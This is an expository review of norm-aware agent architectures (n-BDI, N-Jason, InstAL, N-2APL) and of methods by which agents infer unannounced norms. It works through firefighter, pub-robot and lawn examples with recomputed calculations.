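⟨obligation, abort(gateHouse), self, risky(gateHouse), fireExtinguished(gateHouse), none, none⟩

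Criado and colleagues justify the multiplication on the grounds that the three conditions are independent, so their joint certainty is the product. That is sound for the two beliefs, but salience measures importance rather than certainty, so the result of 0.32 is not a 32% chance that the norm applies. An unimportant norm that certainly applies can get the same score as a vital one that probably doesn't, and from then on the agent cannot tell them apart.

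This also means that less salient norms take less evidence to end. When the agent comes to believe that the fire is out, it subtracts the certainty of that belief from the norm's relevance, stopping at zero. If it is 0.2 certain, the relevance falls from 0.32 to 0.12. If it is 0.32 certain, the agent stops considering the detached norm, even though it thinks the fire is probably still burning.

### Deciding whether to obey

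The agent now compares what it expects to happen if it obeys with what it expects if it doesn't. The possible consequences include the required act itself, any reward or sanction, and whatever else the agent believes will follow. Each has a probability p and a desirability d. Desirability runs from −1 to 1 and is the agent's desire for the outcome minus its desire to avoid it. The agent takes the average desirability on each side, weighted by probability, and subtracts:

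willingness = (Σ p × d / Σ p, if it obeys) − (Σ p × d / Σ p, if it violates)

The fireman agent wants to survive and wants the victims to survive, both with degree 1. It has no desire for or against aborting as such. It believes that it has a 0.5 chance of surviving if it aborts and, because the nearest victim is far away, a 0.25 chance of saving someone if it carries on. The norm has no sanction or reward. On each side, the act itself (aborting or carrying on) has probability 1 and desirability 0, so it adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top:

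average if it aborts = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

average if it carries on = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20

willingness = 0.33 − 0.20 = 0.13

If this value exceeds a compliance threshold, the agent creates a desire to do what the norm requires or, for a prohibition, to avoid the forbidden state. In the example, the value of 0.13 exceeds the threshold of 0.05. It would also exceed the threshold of 0.08 that worked best in the fire-rescue simulation.

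The strength of the new desire is the relevance times the willingness:

0.32 × 0.13 ≈ 0.04

(The paper prints this calculation as 0.32 × 0.01, but its result of 0.04 is correct.) The agent now has a desire of degree 0.04 to abort the rescue. Criado and colleagues write that a plan can achieve this desire, so the agent drops its intention to continue, forms an intention to abort, and leaves the building.

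An n-BDI agent has a motive to comply without any threat of punishment, which is an advantage over earlier work. Criado and colleagues criticise a design by López y López and others because its agents comply only when they know of an enforcement mechanism. The fireman agent obeys because it expects a better outcome if it does.

The agent can abort a rescue directly, but signing in at the front desk is an institutional fact. Criado, Argente and colleagues provide the step that links physical actions to institutional facts in *Reasoning About Constitutive Norms in BDI Agents*. If r7 wants to be signed in with degree 0.5, and is 0.8 certain that it is in the context where sending its code counts as signing in, it gets a desire of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to send the code. If it then becomes 0.9 certain that the code went through, it believes with certainty 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 that it has signed in. This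 step needs no willingness test, because the agent is only finding a physical means to something it already wants.

The companion rule for negative conclusions is less safe. Under it, the agent concludes that the institutional fact does not hold if the physical act has not happened. Suppose the building accepts either a code or a badge. If r7 has scanned its badge but sent no code, it will infer from the badge rule that it has signed in and from the companion rule for codes that it hasn't.

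### Adding a sanction

Now suppose that the fire service suspends any fireman who stays in a building that is too risky, and that the agent wants to avoid suspension with degree 0.6. Suspension joins the consequences of breaking the norm, with desirability −0.6. Criado and colleagues assume perfect enforcement, so its probability is 1:

willingness = 0.33 − (0 − 0.6 + 0.25)/(1 + 1 + 0.25) = 0.33 + 0.16 = 0.49

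The new desire rises from 0.04 to 0.32 × 0.49 ≈ 0.16, which is the direction one would expect.

Enforcement is rarely perfect, and Criado and colleagues note that an agent able to perceive the real probability of punishment may use it instead of assuming that punishment is certain. With a one-in-ten chance of suspension, willingness falls from 0.49 to 0.19. The assumption is therefore easy to remove from the formula if the agent can estimate the chance of getting caught. An agent that keeps the assumption will be too obedient wherever inspections are rare.

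The averaging is a more serious problem. An outcome the agent doesn't care about adds nothing to the top of the fraction, but its probability still adds to the bottom, so it pulls the average towards zero. If the agent is indifferent to suspension, the average for breaking the norm falls from 0.25/1.25 = 0.20 to 0.25/2.25 = 0.11, and its willingness to obey rises from 0.13 to 0.22. A punishment that means nothing to the agent therefore makes it more obedient, and has more effect than a one-in-ten chance of a punishment it wants to avoid.

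Dilution can also reverse the decision. Suppose there is no sanction, but the agent knows that if it aborts it will have to file a report, which it doesn't mind doing. The average for obeying falls to 0.5/2.5 = 0.20, the same as for carrying on. Willingness is then zero, so including the report in the average makes the agent stay in the burning building.

| Situation | Average if it aborts | Average if it carries on | Willingness | New desire to abort |
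|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Certain suspension, unwelcome | 0.33 | −0.16 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| One-in-ten chance of suspension, unwelcome | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Certain suspension, agent indifferent | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| No sanction, but a report to file after aborting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | none |

Deleting the outcomes to which the agent is indifferent would not by itself fix this. In the original example, one of those outcomes is the act of aborting itself. Without it, the average for obeying would be 0.5/0.5 = 1, and without its counterpart, the average for carrying on would be 0.25/0.25 = 1. The chances of survival would cancel out of both fractions, and willingness would be zero. So the example works only if indifferent outcomes lower the averages, and how much they do so depends on how many consequences the agent happens to have listed.

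Adding the values instead of averaging them would avoid the problem. The agent would get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 without a sanction, and the same with a suspension or a report that it doesn't care about. But sums have no fixed upper limit, so the designer would have to choose the threshold differently and find another way to keep desires between 0 and 1.

### What salience changes

Salience affects how strong the desire to obey is, but not whether the agent forms it, because the willingness formula uses only the agent's beliefs and desires. If the three experts had agreed on a salience of 0.05, willingness would still be 0.13 and the norm would still pass the threshold, but the resulting desire would have a strength of about 0.003 instead of 0.04. If willingness were 0.04, the agent would form no desire to obey even if every expert gave the norm a salience of 1. The agent's certainty that the building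 is risky also affects only the strength of the desire.

Salience can therefore affect the agent's behaviour only if the strength of the new desire matters in the decision phase, which is the part Criado and colleagues explain least. Before the norm takes effect, the agent intends to continue the rescue with degree 1. Afterwards it has a desire to abort with degree 0.04, and this weaker desire prevails over the intention to continue. They give no calculation for this step.

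One possible explanation is that the 1 is out of date. Casali and colleagues treat an intention as the result of a trade-off between the costs and benefits of reaching a goal, so the agent might recalculate the value of continuing. But then it would presumably count its other desires too. Leaving gives it a 0.5 chance of surviving, continuing gives it a 0.25 chance of saving a victim, and it wants both equally. If the two plans have similar costs, it would leave even without the norm, so the extra 0.04 would not change its decision.

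The other possibility is that any desire from a norm replaces the current intention, as long as the agent has a plan for it. This fits the wording of the example better, but a desire of 0.003 would then work as well as one of 0.04, and the agent would obey a trivial norm as readily as a vital one. Anyone who builds an n-BDI agent from the paper has to decide how desires from norms compete with existing intentions, and that rule will determine whether the experts' opinions about importance affect what the agent does.

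## How N-Jason agents act on obligations sent by an institution

An N-Jason agent receives detached norms from an institution, a separate program that monitors events and works out when general norms apply. An n-BDI agent receives the general norms and has to work this out itself. The fireman agent in N-Jason would get an obligation to leave the gatehouse by a certain time instead of the general rule about risky rescues.

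### How the institution produces an obligation

Lee and colleagues use institutions written in the specification language InstAL. Some of the facts that such an institution keeps track of describe the setting, such as which robot is in which building. Others are powers, permissions and obligations. A power gives an event its institutional effect. If the building withdraws the power to sign in outside opening hours, r7 can still send its code, but this no longer counts as signing in. A permission means that an event can occur without a violation. An obligation has the form

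obl(act, deadline, violation)

and requires the act to happen before the deadline. Otherwise the event named in the third place occurs.

In InstAL, the front-desk rule would look roughly like this, with R for any robot and B for any building:

enter(R, B) generates arrive(R, B);

arrive(R, B) initiates obl(signIn(R, B), timeout(R, B), trespass(R, B));

sendCode(R, B) generates signIn(R, B);

When a sensor reports that r7 has entered building b1, the institution records an arrival, and the arrival creates an obligation to sign in. If r7 sends its code before the timeout, it has signed in and fulfilled the obligation. If the timeout comes first, the institution records a trespass.

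Tina Balke, Marina De Vos and Julian Padget explain how an institution updates its state in *Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, and Norms in Agent System VII* (edited by Cranefield, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2012). After each observed event, the institution finds all the further events which that event generates. It adds a violation for each event that lacked permission and each obligation that went unfulfilled. Then it applies the consequences of all these events to get the next state. A compiler translates the InstAL rules into a logic program, so designers can use the same rules to test an institution in advance and to run it.

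### What reaches the agent

*Governing Intelligent Virtual Agent Behaviour with Norms* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2013) connects an institution of this kind to characters in Second Life, an online virtual world. A Jason program makes each character's decisions. The character turns what it observes into symbols and publishes them to both the program and the institution. The institution sends back permissions and obligations, which the program receives as percepts. For example, when an elderly person arrives at a queue, the social norm is for the waiting characters to make space at the front. A waiting agent's program may be unable to interpret the arrival, but the institution recognises the situation and sends an obligation that the program can use. *Towards polite virtual agents using social reasoning techniques* (Lee, Li and Padget, 2013) applies the approach to politeness among characters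 moving through crowds.

The agent doesn't have to obey. If it automatically adopted every obligation as a goal, the institution would in effect be regimenting it. In the Second Life design, the agent performs the required act if doing so satisfies one of its beliefs or a subgoal of its main goal. Otherwise it ignores the obligation and may face a sanction. Read literally, this rule gives the agent little reason to comply. For example, letting someone in at the front doesn't help a character that wants to get through the door, so it would make space only if its program already gave it some reason to.

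An agent that receives obligations without the rules behind them needs no count-as reasoning, and each obligation already applies to the agent's own case. If the building's managers decide that robots carrying food must sign in at the kitchen, they edit one specification, and every visiting robot gets the right obligation from then on.

The drawback is that the agent cannot anticipate an obligation. r7 doesn't find out that it has to sign in until it is in the lobby. If it had the rule itself, it could have worked out before leaving that the delivery would include a stop at the desk, and perhaps delivered a more urgent parcel first. An N-Jason agent also can't predict what other agents will have to do, whereas an n-BDI agent can do so by creating detached norms for them.

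*Normative Run-Time Reasoning for Institutionally-Situated BDI Agents* (Balke, De Vos and colleagues, 2011) gives the agent some of this foresight by letting it query the institution about the current state and the likely consequences of its own actions. The longer version, in the collection edited by Cranefield and colleagues, adds general questions about what might happen later. An agent like r7 could then ask what would follow if it entered the building, without holding any of the rules itself.

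The case study concerns mobile phones that each download part of a file and share it with phones nearby. Downloading uses more battery than receiving from a neighbour, so every phone has an incentive to receive pieces without sending any. The norm forbids a phone that has received a piece from receiving another until it has sent one. Before sending its last piece, an agent checks whether its partner would violate the norm by accepting it, and if so, keeps the piece.

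In the version of the model that Balke and colleagues used to test the norm, a phone that breaks it loses the power to receive and so drops out of the group. This penalty can't be enforced in a live system, because the phones broadcast their data and nobody can stop an offender from listening. The institution therefore only records the violation, which other agents can take into account when they next meet the offender. Balke and colleagues acknowledge that the component answering all the queries could become a bottleneck, or bring down the whole system if it failed, and they suggest running copies of it.

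The phones' programmer had to know about the sharing norm, because she wrote the plans that query it and handle the result. JaCaMo, a larger platform for Jason agents, also lets the programmer decide how agents respond to norms. According to lecture slides from Mines Saint-Étienne, a French engineering school, it combines Jason with CArtAgO, which handles the environment, and Moise, which handles organisations and their roles and norms. JaCaMo comes with a file of ready-made plans called "org-obedient". An example program on the Moise website includes this file and a plan that prints a message when a norm has failed. A programmer who wanted a less obedient agent could leave the file out and write her own plans.

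Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2012), in *Programming Norm-Aware Agents*, object that the Jason agents in JaCaMo have no explicit mechanism for reasoning about norms, deadlines and sanctions. This is a reasonable complaint about what the platform supplies, though a programmer could still write that reasoning herself.

### Finding a plan for an unforeseen obligation

Lee and colleagues want an agent to act on an obligation that its programmer never mentioned, provided it already has a suitable plan. Their example is a robot that serves beer in a pub. A fire alarm goes off, and an institution sends everyone inside an obligation to be at the exit:

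obl(at(0, 0), 115, 100)

The exit is at coordinates (0, 0), the deadline is time 115, and the obligation's priority is 100. InstAL puts events in the second and third places of an obligation, so someone has to convert them into numbers first. The robot's program has no plan for fire alarms, but it has one for moving to any point (X, Y).

An ordinary Jason agent would not use that plan, because the plan responds to a new goal, at(X, Y), and the obligation arrives as a new belief. The agent therefore ignores the obligation and may be punished for breaking a norm it was physically able to follow. Programmers usually avoid this by writing plans for the norms they expect and ranking those plans above the agent's others. Lee and colleagues object that the agent still doesn't notice new norms, and that the fixed ranking turns the expected norms into hard constraints that it cannot choose to break.

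Their solution builds on a proposal by van Riemsdijk and colleagues to use an agent's "pre-existing capabilities" when it meets an unknown norm. If no plan responds directly to the obligation, the interpreter begins a step called event reconsideration. It extracts the required act, the deadline and the priority, and puts them together as a goal:

+!at(0, 0)[deadline(115), priority(100)]

The agent then searches its plan library for a plan that responds to this goal. If it finds one, it adds the obligation to its event queue. If it finds none, perhaps because the institution and the programmer used different words for the same act, it stores the obligation as a belief but does not act on it.

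The interpreter queues the original obligation, not the goal it has just built, to keep the agent's duties separate from its own aims. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, an agent already intends to go to a certain place by time 1000, with priority 5, and then receives an obligation to be there by 1030, with priority 10. The agent ends up with two intentions that use the same plan but have different deadlines and priorities, so it can compare them. The algorithms contain no step for merging the two intentions, so the agent would set aside time for the same trip twice.

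The next step is option reconsideration, which begins when the interpreter reaches the obligation in the queue. The interpreter again finds no plan that responds to the obligation directly, so it rebuilds the goal and retrieves the matching plans. This time it also checks their context conditions. For example, the robot's plan for moving to (X, Y) is usable only if the robot isn't already there. The interpreter picks one usable plan and makes it an intention with the obligation's deadline and priority.

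Lee and colleagues also formally define when an agent can execute a new norm, but the definition seems to contain a mistake. One condition requires the extracted goal to already be among the agent's events. Before the alarm, the robot had no goal of going to the exit, so the definition would exclude the case it is meant to cover. The algorithm omits this condition and works better without it.

### Fitting the obligation into a schedule

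The robot now has to decide between leaving and serving beer. For this, N-Jason borrows from two earlier languages.

*Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* (Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan, 2011) presents AgentSpeak(RT), which adds deadlines, priorities and estimated running times to AgentSpeak(L). The language does not deal with norms. The paper's example is a trading agent that must place bids before auctions close. The developer chooses a level of confidence, such as 0.9, and the agent allows each plan enough time to finish with that probability.

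N-2APL, introduced by Alechina and colleagues, applies the same kind of scheduling to norms. Its agent adopts an obligation as a goal with a deadline, and the goal's priority depends on how important it is to the agent to avoid the sanction. Suppose a researcher has agreed to review a paper by Friday at five, and the organisers will blacklist her if she is late. She may still miss the deadline because of a family emergency that she considers more important. An N-2APL agent complies to avoid the sanction, so unlike the n-BDI fireman, it doesn't need to see anything good in what the norm requires.

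N-Jason takes its syntax and most of its scheduler from AgentSpeak(RT). Like N-2APL, it assumes that the running time of each plan is fixed and known in advance. An intention τ is feasible if

ne(τ) + et(τ) − ex(τ) ≤ dl(τ)

Here ne(τ) is the time at which the agent will next work on the intention, et(τ) is the total time the intention needs, ex(τ) is the time already spent on it, and dl(τ) is its deadline. For example, if an intention needs 10 units of time, 4 of which are already spent, and the agent can resume it at time 104, it will finish at 104 + 10 − 4 = 110.

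Jason agents carry out one intention at a time, so a job's starting time depends on what comes before it. The scheduler in AgentSpeak(RT) therefore tests whole sets. It puts the intentions in order of deadline and checks that each one would finish in time after all those ahead of it. With the current time written as "now", the condition for the i-th intention is

now + Σ (et(τⱼ) − ex(τⱼ)) ≤ dl(τᵢ), summed over j = 1 to i

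The scheduler starts with an empty set and considers the intentions from highest to lowest priority. It adds an intention if the enlarged set passes the test and drops it otherwise. It then sorts the accepted intentions by deadline, and the agent starts on the first. The scheduler repeats the procedure when new events arrive, so an urgent obligation can interrupt or displace work in progress.

The scheduler doesn't always find the best schedule. Alechina and colleagues describe three plans of equal priority, where the first is incompatible with the other two but those two are compatible with each other. If the scheduler considers the first plan before the others, it keeps one plan when it could have kept two. They accept this because finding the best set is NP-complete, while their method takes time that grows only with the square of the number of plans. They also assume that one goal of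 higher priority outweighs any number of goals of lower priority, so a robot that schedules this way would serve one high-priority customer even if that meant failing to serve ten lower-priority ones.

An N-2APL agent drops a plan if its effects would violate a prohibition that matters more than the plan's goal. An N-Jason agent instead compares the forbidden event with the intention itself, and keeps a matching intention only if it has a higher priority than the prohibition. If someone forbids the pub robot to be at (2, 3), it should recognise that it must not adopt the goal of going there. But it might still deliver a beer to that seat, because the plan for doing so responds to an order, and being at (2, 3) is only an effect of the plan.

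### The pub robot's schedule

At time 100, the robot receives three requests for beer. Serving a customer takes 10 units of time. Lee and colleagues write that request 2 is not feasible and that the robot drops it. They then schedule request 1 before request 3 because, they say, it has an earlier deadline. But the two requests have the same deadline, and the robot has time for all three:

| Request | Deadline | Priority | Schedule as printed | Schedule recomputed |
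|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from seat (2, 3) | 130 | 20 | 100–110 | 110–120 |
| 2, from seat (1, 1) | 115 | 10 | dropped | 100–110 |
| 3, from seat (3, 3) | 130 | 10 | 110–120 | 120–130 |

The scheduler considers request 1 first, because of its priority, and accepts it. When it adds request 2, it puts it at the front, because of its earlier deadline. Request 2 then finishes at 110 and request 1 at 120, both in time. Request 3 finishes at 130, exactly on its deadline. (Requests 1 and 3 could also swap places.)

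The printed result would be correct if the robot had to serve the most important customer first. Request 2 would then finish at 120, 5 units late. But the algorithm uses priority only to decide which jobs to keep. It orders them by deadline. The mistake may come from the trading example by Vikhorev and colleagues, which has very similar wording. In that example the second request really is impossible, since it arrives at time 1000, takes 20 units and is due at 1010.

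Suppose the fire alarm goes off at time 104, while the robot is serving request 2. Moving to the exit takes 5 units and has priority 100, so the scheduler accepts it first. Request 1 comes next and also fits. The remaining 6 units of request 2 fit as well, because 104 + 5 + 6 = 115, which is the deadline for both request 2 and the exit. Request 1 would then finish at 125. Adding request 3 would push the last job to 135, so the scheduler drops request 3. If the scheduler had considered request 3 before request 2, it would have kept request 3 and dropped the half-finished request 2. Requests 2 and 3 have equal priority, so which one it keeps depends on the order the programmer has set for ties.

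The robot obeys a norm that its program doesn't mention, which is what Lee and colleagues set out to show. Its other behaviour is less impressive. Since request 2 and the exit have the same deadline, the robot might finish delivering the beer before it leaves. After reaching the exit, it will go back into the pub to serve request 1, because the obligation was only to be at the exit by 115. In the printed version, too, the robot still has request 3 on its schedule after evacuating.

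An institution written in InstAL could withdraw permission to re-enter, but N-Jason does not use permissions in its reasoning, and the institution cannot send an explicit prohibition instead because InstAL has none. The running times are also a problem, because if the robot breaks off a delivery to go to the exit, the scheduler still counts the time already spent on that delivery as progress, even though the robot may now be further from the table than when it started.

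### How the sanction enters

In an InstAL obligation, the third term names the event, such as a trespass, that follows a breach. The fire-alarm message has the number 100 in its place. Lee and colleagues explain in a footnote that this value normally indicates how serious the violation is, with a higher value meaning a higher priority. The robot uses nothing else about the sanction in its reasoning, so it can't tell a fine from expulsion. It also can't consider the chance of getting caught, as the train passenger in Winikoff and colleagues' example does, or how much it would mind the punishment, as the n-BDI fireman does with suspension.

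N-2APL also reduces sanctions to a ranking, but the agent's programmer supplies it, so it can reflect how much that agent cares about being blacklisted. In the pub example, the priority arrives with the obligation, so the institution decides how the obligation ranks against the robot's own goals. This makes sense for a fire alarm, as long as both sides use the same scale. But if customers' requests never go above 20, an institution could also send an obligation to wipe the tables with priority 100, and the robot would wipe the tables instead of filling an order whenever it didn't have time for both.

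Priority matters only when an N-Jason agent has to give something up. If the agent has a usable plan for an obligation and enough time to carry it out alongside its more important work, it complies whether the priority is 1 or 100, unless a prohibition stands in the way. A train passenger built this way, with time to spare at the station, would buy a ticket even if the ticket were very expensive and the fine trivial, because the agent doesn't consider money when scheduling. N-Jason therefore only partly answers Lee and colleagues' own complaint about hard constraints, since the agent can break a norm for lack of time but can't decide that the norm isn't worth following.

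### A fixed strategy, and what older agents gain

An N-Jason agent's strategy for complying with norms is part of the interpreter, and programmers can adjust it only through the deadlines, priorities and running times they attach to events and plans. In JaCaMo and N-2APL, by contrast, programmers can write the strategy themselves. Lee and colleagues concede that programmers cannot design rules for an N-Jason agent to misbehave intentionally.

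They also warn that behaviour triggered by an unknown norm may look unpredictable or unwanted to the agent's programmer. Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) repeat the warning in milder terms in *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents*, a two-page summary of the design. The pub robot's programmer wrote a plan for moving around so that the robot could reach customers. Once the robot runs on N-Jason, any institution that sends it messages can use the same plan to send it somewhere else, so the programmer can no longer tell from the program alone when the robot will use the plan.

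The evidence for the design is thin. Lee and colleagues built a prototype on top of Jason and used the pub example to illustrate the design in principle, but left experiments and a mathematical analysis of its performance for later. They also planned to have the agent detect violations that its own scheduling causes. Without that, an agent that drops an obligation for lack of time doesn't detect that it is about to break a norm, so it can't warn anyone or apologise.

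N-Jason may not keep one of the main guarantees of AgentSpeak(RT), so a mathematical analysis would be useful. Vikhorev and colleagues prove that an AgentSpeak(RT) agent responds to any event by the end of the next reasoning cycle, even if only by deciding to ignore it. Their proof assumes limits on things like the number of possible beliefs and goals, and relies on the agent going through all waiting events in every cycle. An agent that handles one event per cycle might never reach some events if others kept arriving. N-Jason's main algorithm also goes through all the events, but its formal semantics, like Jason's, has the agent select one at a time, which could leave a fire alarm waiting behind drink orders.

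Lee and colleagues defend the fixed strategy by arguing that it makes older agents norm-aware automatically. Without further engineering, an institution could guide an agent that has no rules about compliance. Neither JaCaMo nor N-2APL offers this, since someone has to write plans or preferences for each agent. It would be an advantage for an organisation with hundreds of old agents and nobody left who understands their code.

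"Automatically" is a little too strong, though, because the feasibility test needs a running time for every plan, and plans written for ordinary Jason don't have one. Lee and colleagues make the running time optional but don't say what the interpreter assumes if it is missing. If it assumed zero, the agent would take on obligations it had no time to fulfil, and if it assumed infinity, the agent would never accept an obligation with a deadline. Somebody would therefore have to add estimates to the old plans, which is still much less work than rewriting them.

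The default settings would also affect how an older agent behaves, because a goal has priority 0 and no deadline unless the programmer specifies otherwise. The agent's own goals would always come after any obligation with a deadline. It would never drop them for being late, but a steady stream of obligations could postpone them indefinitely. In BOID's terms, the agent would become social without anyone choosing this.

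## Inferring norms from what other agents do

An n-BDI or N-Jason agent learns of a norm only if somebody sends it a message, but many norms are never announced. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, imagine a cafeteria in an unfamiliar country where no sign mentions trays. One diner takes a tray to a rack, a second leaves one on the table, and a third scolds the second. Most newcomers who saw this would return their own trays.

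Tan and Ong asked 200 Americans to judge a story like this one and another about dropping paper in the street. The participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after seeing a bystander object. Three statistical models that included both norms and personal desires predicted these judgements well, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. The support is less clear in the tray story than in the litter story, because a model with desires but no norms reached 0.94 there, as high as one of the three.

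Software agents have further reasons to infer norms. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented in 2013) points out that a society may lack the bandwidth to send its norms to every newcomer, or may share no vocabulary with newcomers. Some of its norms may also exist only in practice. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) adds that an informant may be malicious and that norms change after the newcomer has heard them.

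### Finding a norm and making one

Some systems monitor agents and produce rules that no agent followed before. IRON, by Javier Morales and colleagues, monitors simulated traffic. When two cars collide, it proposes a norm against the move that led to the collision, and later keeps or drops the norm depending on how well it works. Andreasa Morris-Martin and colleagues let the agents themselves request a new or revised norm while the system is running. *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems* starts from existing norms and a record of how agents behaved under them. Its system generates candidate revisions, selects one and enforces it with sanctions.

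Alechina, Dastani and Logan define norm synthesis as generating norms that, when enforced, give a system the properties its designer wants. It is easy to confuse with norm inference because both begin with observation. Suppose two delivery robots keep colliding where corridors cross in r7's building. A synthesiser might produce the rule "give way to the robot on your right". An inferring agent would watch robots that already give way and conclude that they follow that rule. This conclusion can be false, because the robots may have no rule at all. The synthesised rule doesn't describe anything yet, so it can be useless or harmful but not false.

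The synthesiser also needs the authority to put its rule into force, and then it has to tell the robots about it. For r7, a synthesised norm would therefore be a declared norm.

### EMIL's norm recogniser

Counting what most people do is not enough to find a norm, since they may all arrive at nine only because of the school run. EMIL-A, an agent design from a European research project on how norms emerge, therefore requires two kinds of evidence. *How Social Norms Can Make the World More Regular and Better* (Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte, 2013) describes the part of EMIL-A that recognises norms.

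Each input specifies the agent that acted or spoke, the action concerned, the type of input, and the observer. An input can be a piece of behaviour or one of four types of message: a plain assertion ("Paul answers when asked"), a request ("could you answer?"), a statement of what one must, must not or may do, or a judgement of right and wrong ("it is impolite not to answer").

A "must" or a judgement goes straight to the upper layer of the agent's working memory, where it becomes a candidate norm. The agent then pays closer attention to behaviour, assertions and requests with the same content. If the share of the population that complies exceeds a threshold, the candidate becomes a normative belief, and the agent moves it to a long-term store. The agent forgets the candidate if it finds no more matching evidence within a fixed time.

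Suppose the threshold is 60%. If r7 hears the guard say that visitors must sign in, and then sees seven out of ten visitors do so, it forms the belief that signing in is a norm. Without the remark, r7 would not form this belief even if all ten visitors appeared to sign in, which is sensible because they might be picking up maps at the desk. It also would not form the belief if it heard the remark but saw nobody act on it.

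The agent ranks its stored norms by salience and updates the ranking as new evidence arrives. EMIL-A thus offers one way n-BDI's experts could get a number like 0.75, although salience depends on what the agent happens to have seen.

An agent of this kind falls between those that are told norms and those that infer them from behaviour. It can find a norm only after somebody says "must", though the speaker needs no authority and need not be addressing the agent. Cranefield and colleagues object that the observer must already know how to interpret such remarks, and a newcomer to a society may not.

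Cecconi and colleagues simulate agents on a grid whose cells the agents can colour red, black or grey. An agent may try to avoid clashing with the colours around it, copy its neighbours or, if it can recognise norms, use the colour that its most salient norm prescribes. They aim to compare a population that recognises norms with one that does not. The agents' normative decisions depend only on the norm recogniser, so the simulations cannot show what would happen if agents could recognise a norm and reject it.

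In an earlier simulation, a barrier stopped agents from moving between social settings. Andrighetto, Campennì and colleagues (2009) report in *Normal = Normative* that agents with the recogniser could then form new norms regardless of which actions were most frequent. This suggests that the recogniser does more than count how often each action occurs.

### Mining the record for sanctions

An agent can also infer prohibitions from the sanctions it observes, without anyone saying "must". *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* describes an agent that records events and looks for sequences that tend to come before a sanction. It uses association rule mining, which shops use to find products that customers often buy together. If people in a park are often shouted at just after they drop litter, the agent treats littering as a candidate prohibition.

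Obligations are harder to find in this way because the cause of the sanction is something that did not happen. The miner has to compare two sets of records. Suppose r7 has watched the lobby all morning:

- visitors whom the guard escorted out: enter, take lift
- visitors whom he left alone: enter, sign in, take lift

The sequence "enter, take lift" occurs in the record of every visit that ended badly. The miner then searches the other records for longer sequences that contain those two events in the same order. Each of them has "sign in" between the two events, so signing in becomes a candidate obligation. If the successful visitors had also all greeted the guard, r7 would have two candidates and could not choose between them from the records. r7 could then ask another visitor which one is the norm, an easier question than "what are the rules here?"

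The agent needs to recognise a sanction before it knows the norm behind it. Cranefield and colleagues consider this reasonable, since anyone can tell that a person shouting at another is displeased without hearing the words. They see a bigger problem in societies where people mostly comply. If every visitor signs in, a guard never escorts anyone out, so the agent sees no sanctions from which to infer the norm, however firm it is.

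### Comparing what agents did with what they could have done

Oren and Meneguzzi consider the case in which every agent complies with the norms. Their method infers norms from the options that agents had but never took. It assumes that all the agents share one unchanging plan library and that the observer knows it.

One of their examples is a norm against travelling via London. An observer sees someone fly from Aberdeen to Amsterdam and then to Paris, and first works out which plan produced these actions. A plan library has the same structure as a grammar, because a task breaks down into smaller tasks much as a sentence breaks down into phrases. The observer can therefore parse the actions as it would a sentence. Here the parse gives the task "travel from Aberdeen to Paris".

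The observer then updates its lists of possible obligations and possible prohibitions. It assumes that nobody breaks norms, so because the traveller passed through Amsterdam, it rules out a prohibition on doing so and keeps "must pass through Amsterdam" as a possible obligation. Next it generates the other plans that would have achieved the same task from the same starting point. One of these goes via London, so the observer adds "must not pass through London" to the possible prohibitions.

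If the next traveller goes via Dublin, the observer removes the obligation to pass through Amsterdam. It keeps the possible prohibition on going via London as long as travellers avoid the city. But if a single traveller goes via London, the observer removes the prohibition permanently, even though the traveller may have broken it.

Oren and Meneguzzi therefore add a second version that counts the evidence for and against each possible norm. It accepts a norm if the ratio of evidence for to evidence against exceeds a threshold, or if there is no evidence against it. At the end, it deletes any pair of norms where one obliges and the other forbids the same thing in the same context.

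The printed algorithm defeats its purpose because it never adds to the tally against an obligation, so anything that anyone has done even once counts as obligatory. Suppose nine travellers avoid London and one goes through it. The tally for the prohibition is nine to one, which should be enough. But the algorithm also treats the lone traveller's trip as evidence for the obligation "must pass through London", and it records no evidence against that obligation. The last step finds the contradiction and deletes both norms, so one violation still removes the prohibition. A simple fix is to count it against the obligation whenever an agent completes the task without going through London.

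Even with the repair, the method would find norms that do not exist. People may avoid a route because it is slow or expensive, and the basic method ignores both. They may all pass through a place because there is no other way. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge both problems and suggest that some of the false obligations could be informal conventions. In unpublished work, they tried the approach on a simulated road network. It found the forbidden and obligatory places as long as every driver complied, but produced false obligations when given only a few journeys. They left a detailed evaluation of the published version for later.

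### Odds for and against a norm

The methods so far each throw away useful evidence. A miner learns little from people who comply, and plan recognition in its basic form cannot cope with people who don't. A Bayesian observer can use both, because it asks of every observation how much more likely it would be if the norm existed than if it did not:

new odds = old odds × P(observation if there is a norm) / P(observation if there is no norm)

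Suppose r7 has to get from the street to the office building, and the path between them goes round a lawn. r7 considers whether a norm forbids crossing the grass. It assumes that 40% of walkers would cross if there were no such norm, and 5% if there were. It starts with odds of 1 to 99 that the norm exists, a probability of 1%.

Each walker who keeps to the path multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.58. This is weak evidence, because most people would have kept to the path anyway. But ten such walkers multiply the odds by (0.95/0.60)^10, or about 99, which makes the odds even.

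Then someone walks across. If r7 doesn't see what happens next, the crossing multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or 1/8, and lowers the probability from 50% to 11%.

Seeing a violation can make a norm more probable if the violator is rebuked, for example if a gardener shouts at the walker. Suppose rebukes follow half of all crossings if there is a norm, and 1% if there is none, since some people shout even when no norm has been broken. The chance that a walker crosses and is rebuked is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 under the norm and 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 without it. The ratio is 6.25, so even odds become 6.25 to 1 in favour of the norm, a probability of 86%.

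| What r7 sees | Chance if there is a norm | Chance if there is none | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker keeps to the path | 0.95 | 0.60 | × 1.58 |
| Walker crosses, aftermath unseen | 0.05 | 0.40 | ÷ 8 |
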